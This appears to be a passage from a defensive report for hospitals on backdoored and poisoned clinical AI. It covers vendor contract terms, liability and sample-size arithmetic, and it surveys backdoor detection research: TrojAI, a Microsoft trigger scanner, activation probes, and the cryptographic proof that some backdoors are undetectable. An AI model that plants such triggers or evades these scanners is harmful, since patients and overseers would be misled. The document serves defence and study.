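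Under the sample wording, the vendor must support rollback (returning to an earlier version) if an update makes the system unstable or degrades its performance. A poisoned model may cause neither problem, so the clause should also apply after a credible report of tampering. It should also state how many old versions the vendor keeps. In the earlier bill of materials, versions 4.0 to 4.3 of the triage tool used the same base model. If that model turned out to have a backdoor, going back from 4.3 to 4.2 would not remove it, and the hospital would need a version from before 4.0.

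The Council recommends that vendors list all their third-party models, AI services and data providers, report changes to them, and let the hospital reject particular subcontractors. But its sample clauses apply these terms mainly to companies that handle patient records. The university group behind the X-ray tool's base model and the people who labelled the public dataset never see those records. A hospital could close this gap with a sentence such as "Vendor shall identify every model, dataset and labelling contractor used to build the product, and notify Customer before changing any of them."

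Audit rights let the hospital, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's systems and records. The sample clause gives the vendor 30 days' notice and covers facilities, security controls and data handling. The clause would be safer if it named the training data, label logs and fingerprint records, because a vendor could argue that "data handling" refers only to the hospital's own data.

Two other sample clauses could undermine the audit. The licence clause forbids the customer from reverse engineering the model, and a vendor might claim that this rules out examining the weights for a backdoor. The Council's samples protect reports to regulators, but the confidentiality clause covers security assessments and performance benchmarks, so a hospital that found something odd might be unable to tell another hospital. That would be serious because some backdoors would show up only in pooled records.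 Both clauses need an exception for safety and security testing.

The sample wording requires the vendor to give notice of security incidents, model failures and performance anomalies within two hours if they are critical and within 24 hours otherwise. A vendor that reads about a poisoned public dataset could decide that none of these has happened yet and investigate for a month before telling anyone. The hospital can prevent this by starting the notice period when the vendor receives a credible report about any component of the product.

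An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses if someone else makes a claim against it. In the Council's sample, the vendor indemnifies the hospital for claims arising from the AI's outputs if the hospital used the product properly. But another sample clause caps the vendor's total liability. The exceptions to the cap include breaches of data security, gross negligence and privacy violations, but not injury to patients. The Council's commentary, however, warns against inappropriately capping damages for patient harm. A hospital that copied both clauses could recover only part of its loss even if it won its claim.

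Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the vendor can pay, so it is least useful when a shared model fails at many hospitals at once. If a vendor can pay $20 million in total and a backdoor leads to claims of $1 million at each of 100 hospitals, each hospital would get $200,000. The vendor could pay the claim in full if only one hospital were affected.

### Rights the vendor does not have

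A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. If the hospital's contract with the vendor gives it the right to audit the hosted language model's training data, but the vendor's agreement with the model provider contains no such right, the provider can refuse. The hospital may have a claim against the vendor for breach of contract, but that won't give it access to the data.

The same limit applies to notice. If the provider gives the vendor only 14 days' warning before retiring a model, the vendor can't give the hospital the 30 days it promised. The vendors of the two products differ considerably in what they can deliver.

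| Promise to the hospital | X-ray tool | Note-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Delay an update | Possible, because the vendor has the weights | Possible until the provider retires the old model |
| Roll back | Possible if the vendor keeps the old files | Possible only while the provider still runs the old version |
| Audit the training data | Possible for the chest films, though partner hospitals may restrict access; impossible for the deleted photographs | Possible for the vendor's own data; up to the provider for the base model |
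| Report upstream incidents | Limited to what the vendor discovers, since the university group owes it nothing | Limited to what the provider tells the vendor or makes public |
| Pay an indemnity | Possible within the vendor's means | Possible within the vendor's means |

Indemnity is the exception because a vendor can promise to pay for harm it had no power to prevent. It may then be unable to recover the money from its supplier. The university group's licence includes no warranty, and a large model provider's standard terms may cap the provider's liability.

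A hospital should ask which rights the vendor has under its contract with the upstream provider and, if possible, see the relevant terms with the prices removed. A narrow promise that the vendor can keep is more useful for planning than a broad one it can't. For example, if the provider guarantees only 14 days, the hospital knows it must be able to recheck the assistant within that time or work without it.

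The EU AI Act will help with part of this problem. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to set out, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. This requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2028. But the Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the university group would probably have no such obligation to the X-ray vendor.

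### Other guidance for buyers

Health-ISAC, which healthcare companies use to share information about security threats, published a report on AI vendors on July 14, 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* lists recommendations that largely match the Council's. Health-ISAC recommends that hospitals require openness about training data and subcontractors, and that contracts cover model updates and incident reports. It also urges hospitals to assess a vendor's suppliers as well as the vendor, and to keep monitoring a product instead of relying on one assessment. The two organisations' agreement suggests professional consensus, but it isn't evidence that the measures reduce poisoning.

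In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit standards organisation, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, data security, monitoring and staff training in fairly general terms. The proposal most relevant to poisoning is that hospitals confidentially report AI safety events to an independent organisation, which could pool the reports.

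CHAI may later publish more specific advice. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the coalition assembled nearly 100 leaders from health systems, insurers and industry in August 2026. They aim to publish a risk assessment tool and security playbooks by the end of the year.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England relies more on common standards. Its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use, so hospitals don't each have to write their own questionnaire. Separate safety standards require both the maker of a health IT product and the organisation that deploys it to keep a log of hazards and their controls. These standards are not specific to poisoning, but a hospital could enter "the tool gives a low score to a film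 that shows pneumonia" as a hazard and plan for it without knowing the cause.

### What small hospitals can manage

The Council recommends a minimum set of questions for small and rural hospitals and fuller assessments for large ones. It doesn't estimate the cost of either. As a rough illustration, if asking each of the 101 questions, reading the answer and following up takes 15 minutes, one product takes about 25 hours. A hospital with 40 AI products would need about 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's work, not including contract negotiations. Asking only the six poisoning questions about the ten products with the highest impact would take 30 hours, at half an hour per question.

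Hospitals are limited by bargaining power as well as money. The Council lists one-sided contracts among the sector's problems, along with vendors that refuse to sign a hospital's own version of the agreement that US privacy law requires for handling patient records. This list reflects the judgement of people who work in the field and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Small hospitals probably have the least bargaining power, since a vendor loses little revenue if one of them leaves. Vendors may also have little bargaining power with large model providers.

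A small hospital can still reduce the work by asking for the answers and documents that the vendor has already prepared for a larger customer, or by buying through a purchasing group that negotiates for many hospitals. However, a mistake in a shared assessment would affect every hospital that relied on it. If the vendor won't change its standard contract, the hospital can concentrate on a few terms the vendor can easily meet, such as notice of a new base model. It can also set some rules without the vendor's agreement, including how long a low-scored film may wait.

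### Who is liable

The attacker is most obviously at fault for a poisoned model, but an injured patient will rarely be able to identify the attacker, let alone collect damages. In practice, the question is how to divide responsibility among the vendor, the hospital and the clinician. A contract between the hospital and the vendor can settle which of them pays, but it generally can't stop a patient from suing either one.

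Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* describes a proposal under which developers would answer for the integrity of their datasets, health systems for careful purchasing and local validation, and clinicians for appropriate use. This is not current law. The article notes that the US has no coordinated national approach, and that a World Health Organization survey of its European region found only four countries with liability standards for AI errors.

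The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, has pressed for vendors and hospitals to take more of the responsibility for clinical AI. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) dates the AMA's latest framework to October 29, 2026. The framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the technology is outside their control.

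On November 9 the AMA's House of Delegates went further, adopting a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA will also seek legal protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation. These positions would benefit the AMA's members, and they don't change the law.

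An earlier AMA framework is more useful for thinking about particular cases. It assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The AMA wrote it for AI that performs clinical functions, including triage and documentation.

In the case of the missed pneumonia, most of the responsibility would fall on the vendor, which chose the training data, and the hospital, which decided how long a low-scored film could wait. The radiologist had no control over the tool's training and didn't see the film for nine hours. But the doctor who signed the note recommending ibuprofen had just told the patient to avoid it, and so could have prevented the harm. The vendor could still bear some responsibility for that note, especially if it knew that doctors often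 sign drafts without reading them closely.

Not everyone agrees with the AMA that liability should be shared. In Law360, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that the federation's focus on physicians surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. On that view, a record of due diligence could help a hospital defend itself, but it could also hurt the hospital if it shows that staff received a worrying answer and ignored it.

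State legislatures are beginning to put duties on hospitals. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that new California laws make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answerable for how AI behaves in clinical care. One California law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). That might help with a bad draft note, but a radiologist can't judge a film that is still in the queue.

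European law is clearer about manufacturers' liability. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software and applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also can't reduce its liability because someone else's act, such as an attack, contributed to the harm.

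The directive contains a defence that could apply to backdoors. In countries that allow it, a maker isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect. A vendor might argue that no known test could have found the trigger. That argument would be weaker if the false labels were visible in the vendor's own records and nobody had checked them.

The AI Act puts separate duties on the hospital as the deployer of a high-risk system. According to Cognizant's summary, the hospital must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for cases of poisoning, because Abtahi and colleagues expect an attack on a supplier to stay hidden for more than a year.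 By then, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted those from the first patients affected.

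## What testing before use can and cannot show

Local validation, or testing an AI product on a hospital's own patients or records, shows fairly well whether the product works on those patients. It is a poor way to detect a backdoor, a behaviour someone has planted in the product, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Tests designed to find backdoors exist, but most of them need the model's weights, and researchers have tried few of them on medical products.

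### How many hospitals test their AI

Chang and colleagues report a 2024 survey that asked US hospitals using predictive models what share of them they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. Of these hospitals, 82% said they had tested at least a few models for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race. Fewer had tested all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), though both figures had risen since 2023. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none.

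Healthcare Dive reports lower figures from a study in the journal *Health Affairs*, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These nearly match Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models (63% and 44%), so the two sources probably differ only in what they count.

Testing is much less common at hospitals with fewer resources. By what appears to be the stricter measure, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems tested for accuracy in 2024, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The survey doesn't show how many cases each hospital used or whether a bad result ever stopped a purchase. It also covers only predictive AI, not note-writing assistants.

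### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of what local validation can catch is a sepsis model that Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, provided to hospitals. No attacker was involved. The model scored inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

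| | Score high enough for an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (2,552 stays) | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis (35,903 stays) | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

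These figures describe an earlier version of the model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. This advice makes local testing more important, because each hospital that follows it has a slightly different model that nobody else has validated.

Validation worked here because the failure affected many ordinary patients. If someone had instead planted a backdoor that suppressed the alert for patients with a rare combination of test orders, and one of the 2,552 sepsis cases had that combination, the count of missed cases might have risen from 1,709 to 1,710. Alber and colleagues found a similar problem with language models, whose benchmark scores stayed the same after poisoning.

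### How much a random sample can reveal

The arithmetic for spot-checking training data applies to test cases too. If a trigger occurs in a fraction *f* of cases, and the hospital tests *n* at random, then

*chance that no test case contains the trigger = (1 − f)ⁿ*

For a trigger in one case out of 10,000 and a test of 2,000 cases, this is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 2,000 random cases include none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
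|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | About 30,000 |
| Never in ordinary cases | 100% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the attacker adds the trigger by hand at the time of the attack, so no sample of past cases, however large, will include it.

Even these figures overstate the hospital's chance of detecting the backdoor. The backdoor in the X-ray tool gives a low score to films with an unusual side marker, which is an error only if the film shows pneumonia. If one film in ten does, and the marker is equally common on films with and without pneumonia, only one film in 100,000 would expose the backdoor, and a test of 2,000 films would miss it 98% of the time. If the test did include such a film, the error would still be hard to notice. A tool that normally misses 10% of pneumonias would miss about 20 of the 200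 in the sample, and nobody would have reason to single out one more.

Some failures are serious enough that a hospital expects to see none at all, such as a draft note that recommends ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. If 2,000 tests produce no such failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence comes from

*(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%*

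A hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year could therefore still get 150 dangerous ones. The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, or the emergency department if all the test consultations came from weekday clinics.

A hospital can improve its chances of finding a backdoor by choosing test cases with unusual features. If one film in 10,000 has an odd side marker and the archive holds 500,000 films, about 50 of them have it, and staff can test all 50. They can also copy a film, digitally remove the marker and compare the two scores. This doesn't require a diagnosis, because removing the marker should hardly change the score whatever the diagnosis is. For the note-writing assistant, staff can replay a recorded consultation with a different date, department or brand name. Changing the date is useful because some experimental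 backdoors activate in a particular year, and a test run in 2026 won't otherwise contain the year 2027.

Tests like these are cheap, and they expose accidental shortcuts as well as planted ones. But they only work if someone thinks of the marker or the date first.

### Ways of searching for a backdoor

Specialised searches try to find a trigger that the tester has not guessed.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
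|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Usually the weights, and a lot of computing time | There are too many possible triggers to try them all |
| Analysing the weights | The weights, and preferably similar models known to be clean or poisoned | The signs fade in large models |
| Examining internal activity | The weights, and usually some inputs that activate the backdoor | The tester rarely has those inputs |
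| Comparing models | A trusted model of the same kind, and both sets of weights for a close comparison | A backdoor that both models share escapes |

The maker of the X-ray tool could try any of these methods because it has the weights. The hospital could too if its contract provides the model file and permission to examine it. For the note-writing assistant, most of these methods are available only to the provider of the hosted model.

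A vendor may compare the finished X-ray tool with its base model to reassure buyers, but this can reveal only what fine-tuning introduced.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams who had not seen these models submitted software to tell them apart. Successive rounds covered image recognition, several language tasks, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

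Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image models, takes each possible answer and looks for a small change that pushes nearly every image towards it. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a planted trigger. This comparison is less reliable for a triage tool with only two answers, "pneumonia" and "normal", because there are only two changes to compare.

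Analysing the weights was faster because it doesn't require running the model. It worked best on small models, where the teams had reference collections to learn from, and Reese and colleagues report that it got much worse on large ones. A hospital has no such reference collection for a commercial X-ray tool.

In the TrojAI programme, a detection method that did well in one domain often failed in another and needed substantial rework, so no single detection rate can summarise the results. None of the domains that Reese and colleagues list was medical. A vendor that cites a good TrojAI score for its scanner should therefore be able to say which round the score comes from and how closely the models in that round resemble the product.

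The backdoors in the test models may also have been easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. A backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time to be included in the main language-model round. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker could accept a lower success rate if the trigger comes up often or the model has many users, and that a weaker backdoor may leave fainter signs. For example, a triage tool that delayed one in five films containing the trigger could still hurt many patients in a large hospital system.

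TrojAI also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker. For instance, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker who discovered this could exploit it like a planted trigger. So if a scanner finds that the X-ray tool scores films with a certain side marker as normal, that doesn't prove sabotage, but the hospital should stop relying on the tool for those films whatever the cause.

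A reconstructed trigger can also be hard to recognise. In a 2024 competition, teams recovered triggers from an image model with 16 planted behaviours, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. With the second-placed method, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. Staff looking at a chest X-ray might know that something in the image changes the model's score without being able to name it.

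### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Reconstruction is harder for text because of the number of possible phrases. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. A five-token trigger is then one of at least

*32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²*

combinations, far too many to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner developed at Microsoft that shortens the search by getting the model to reveal candidates.

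The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The researchers gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then had it generate text under 510 different word-selection settings. The output often included entire poisoned examples, including the trigger. Software then found recurring strings of characters and cut them into candidate triggers.

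To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of ordinary questions and adds up three measurements:

*score = a × attention paid to the candidate while reading the question + b × unpredictability of the answer + c × likelihood of the model's usual answer*

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* weight the three parts of the score, and a low score is suspicious. A real trigger tends to lower all three parts, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, replies predictably, and departs from its normal answer. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

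| Models scanned | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In the researchers' own comparison on twelve backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner found 83%, while two recent rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, found 77% and 42%. Unlike the scanner, ICLScan requires the planted behaviour to be known in advance. The scanner also doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token out of five did so about half the time.

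The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the same calculation as before, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ is about 0.05. Even a much lower rate would matter to someone scanning a whole repository. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag about nine backdoored ones and 100 clean ones. However, each alarm comes with a suspected trigger that an expert can try on the model, so false alarms are easier to rule out than if the scanner only labeled models "suspicious".

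The 88% detection rate applies to one kind of backdoor. The researchers poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and both planted behaviours came from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The last step of the scan also depends on the behaviour. It looks for similar replies to different questions for one behaviour and uses code-checking software for the other. Someone would have to design a new measure to catch a model that sometimes drafts the wrong dose. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger.

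Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model files, and that the company has not explored its use on models that handle images as well as text. The scanner therefore suits neither of the two invented products as they stand. It would suit a vendor that wants to check an open language model it has downloaded before building a product on it, if the model has no more than about 14 billion weights, the largest size tested. A clean result would be useful to that vendor, and a hospital can reasonably ask for one.

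### Looking inside the model and at its answers

Other researchers look for a backdoor in the patterns of activity that an input produces inside a model. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. The tester records the model's internal activity while the backdoor is active and while it isn't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. For a new input,

*probe score = (average activity with backdoor active − average activity otherwise) · activity on the new input*

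and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active. The TrojAI test teams tried this on 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The result depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained. When the planted reply came straight after the trigger, the average was 0.998, and when it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865.

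These numbers look better than Microsoft's, but the teams already had the triggers and used them to build the probes. A hospital that knew the trigger could block it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation. It used known triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features responded to the trigger but did not control the switch, so disabling the features that respond to a trigger would not reliably disable the backdoor.

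There is some evidence that probes can work without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even when researchers built the probes from generic pairs of statements that didn't include the trigger. But these were laboratory models, and the narrow training researchers use to plant a behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. Poison scattered through a large, varied training set may be harder to detect.

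A search can also produce a clue without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public model that responds to a tag containing the word "deployment". The method's top result was a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which activated the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner recovered the tag almost exactly when run on the same model. For an investigator who can't run that scanner, a group of phrases about one drug or one type of patient would still be a good place to start testing.

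A customer of a hosted service can examine only the model's answers. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's answers strayed in meaning from a set of safe ones, and also asked it control questions with known answers. They caught 85% of the bad cases with no false alarms. But they tested only one model, which they already knew was backdoored, and the method needs the backdoor to produce a noticeably strange answer. This kind of measure would rate a draft note with the wrong dose as nearly the same in meaning as the correct note.

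Tests on medical models are scarce. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a chest X-ray model with a trigger of three by three pixels. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's answer could show where the trigger was. Such maps would help an investigator who already has a suspicious film, such as the one from the woman whose pneumonia the tool missed. They don't help a hospital before purchase because it has no film with the trigger to examine.

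### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor, at least if modern cryptography is sound. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. The attacker keeps a secret key that lets them get the answer they want by slightly changing any input.

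The proof needs an exact meaning for "undetectable". Take any test that runs in a reasonable time, which in the mathematics means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Give it either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if

*chance that the test flags the backdoored model − chance that it flags the honest model ≈ 0*

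A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would then also flag about 5% of these backdoored ones, so its result would not help tell the two apart. The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Tester can only send inputs and read answers | Tester also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types: one based on random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer |
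| What the attacker alters | The model itself, by adding a check for a digital signature | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | Nobody can forge the signature | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are too hard to solve |

In the version that works for any classifier, the altered model checks whether the fine details of an input, such as the last digits of a number, contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original. To find an input that exposes the difference, a tester would have to forge a signature. TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) points out that someone who inspected the model's structure could still notice the added check. In the other version, inspection wouldn't help because the altered model looks like any other of its type.

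The theorem rules out a general guarantee, because a scanner that caught every backdoor in every model without flagging clean ones could also be used to solve problems that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in practice. A scan therefore cannot justify a vendor's claim that its product is "certified backdoor-free".

Scanning can still be useful. The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, not that most are, and the version that holds even when a tester has full access to the model covers two types of model much simpler than a modern X-ray or language model. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training. Someone who posts false web pages or mislabels films has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect it. A scan therefore has a real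 chance of detecting tampering by outsiders and dishonest contractors, who are the more likely attackers on a hospital's supply chain, but a hospital needs other safeguards against a malicious supplier with expert cryptographers.

In principle, a company that rents out computers could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply or check the random numbers used in training, since an attacker might tamper only with those. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that the idea suits a company that provides only computing power. A hospital pays its vendor mostly for expertise, including the choice of data and methods, so there is no agreed procedure to check the training against.

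### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that can remove a backdoor from some models without first detecting it, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The paper compares this to washing hands without checking for germs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, and is wrong for 15% of inputs. Someone may have made it wrong for 17 + 25 in particular. To get the answer safely, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other sums:

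*17 + 60 = 77*

*25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 + 100 = 65)*

*77 + 65 = 42 (because 142 − 100 = 42)*

The user never asks for 17 + 25, so the planted error has no effect. Each of the three sums has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error increasingly unlikely, though the user never learns whether the program was sabotaged.

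This works because addition's structure lets the user rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for predictions where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as a small decision tree. The user can check every assumption they make about the suspect model and only has to send it inputs and read its answers, so in principle the method could work on a hosted service. They guarantee that the corrected answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

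These techniques assume that the true answers are a simple function of the input, such as a linear formula. A simple risk score based on age and a few blood tests might come close to one. But nobody has shown that pneumonia is a simple function of the pixels in an X-ray, and the right wording of a discharge note isn't a simple function of its input. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

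Blurring the input or adding random noise to it is a cruder form of washing. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. But an attacker who expects the noise can use a bigger trigger. Enough noise to cover a large side marker might also hide a faint pneumonia.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor from the model itself. Ordinary safety training often fails to do this, but *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that did better in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. It works on the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explore whether different backdoors have enough in common that removing a known one also weakens an unknown one.

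None of these methods lets a vendor declare a model clean. Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that the problem of completely removing poisoning without harming a model's normal performance is still unsolved, and that a repaired model may still be partly vulnerable. If the vendor has a trustworthy earlier version, going back to it is safer than repairing the poisoned one.

A simpler measure for the X-ray tool is to blank out the side markers and any other writing on each film before the model processes it, in training and in use. This would disable every trigger hidden in a marker, whether or not anyone had discovered it, and would stop the tool from learning an accidental shortcut from one hospital's markers. It would not disable a trigger in the image of the chest itself. The vendor would also have to repeat its accuracy tests, since a tool that had relied on the markers might be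 less accurate without them.

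## Monitoring and audit after deployment

A test before purchase covers only one version of a product and the cases the hospital chose to try. Monitoring means watching the product's results while clinicians use it on patients. In an audit, someone other than the vendor examines the vendor's system or records, with stated access rights.

Monitoring covers far more cases than a test before purchase. A hospital that tried 2,000 X-rays before buying a triage tool may send 100,000 a year through it, including films with a trigger that no test film had, and it can keep monitoring after the vendor changes the model. But monitoring finds harm only after it has reached patients. An audit could find a poisoned model earlier, because the auditor can examine things the hospital never sees, such as the log of who labelled each training film. The audit's findings apply to the version the auditor examined,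 so the next update may make them out of date.

*Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), an FDA request for public comment, observes that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past cases and fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals track missed cases, false alarms and how often users override the product, and compare results by age, gender, race and ethnicity.

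### How long a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed

Suppose the X-ray tool has always flagged 90% of pneumonias in women under 40, and after an update it flags only 80%. To notice this, the hospital has to count confirmed pneumonias in that group and check how many the tool flagged. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

*n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85*

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

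If the group accounts for 10% of the hospital's films, and 1% of the group's films show pneumonia, only one film in 1,000 counts towards the 85. The hospital therefore needs 85,000 films, which takes about ten months at 100,000 a year, even if someone confirms every diagnosis.

| Situation | Confirmed cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Known baseline, every diagnosis confirmed | 85 | 10 months |
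| Staff confirm only half of the diagnoses | 85 | 20 months |
| The hospital watches 20 groups and tightens the test to avoid extra false alarms | 155 | 19 months |
| No known baseline, so the hospital also has to measure the old version | About 200 for each version | 2 years for each version |

After ten months, the tool would have missed about 17 of the 85 pneumonias instead of eight or nine. The delay therefore causes eight or nine extra late readings at this hospital, and could cause more than 800 across 100 similar hospitals. Ten months is within the range that Abtahi and colleagues projected for detecting an attack, but the numbers in this example are invented, and different ones would have given a different answer.

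A backdoor can be harder to notice than this even if it causes a much larger fall. Suppose the tool misses every pneumonia on films with an unusual side marker. If it normally misses one in ten, two misses in a row on marked films would happen by chance only 1% of the time. But if one film in 10,000 has the marker, and 1% of those show pneumonia, the hospital will see a marked film with pneumonia only once every ten years. It would also have to count results for that marker separately, which hardly any hospital would think to do.

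### Pooling results from several hospitals

Ten hospitals of this size that use the same version of the tool could together reach 85,000 films in about a month. They would need to agree on which score counts as a flag and what counts as a confirmed pneumonia.

Pooling speeds up detection only when the hospitals share the fault. If an intruder swapped the weights at one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure would fall from 90% to 89%. Detecting a drop that small would take about 7,200 confirmed cases, or more than seven years, so whoever collects the counts should also compare the hospitals with one another.

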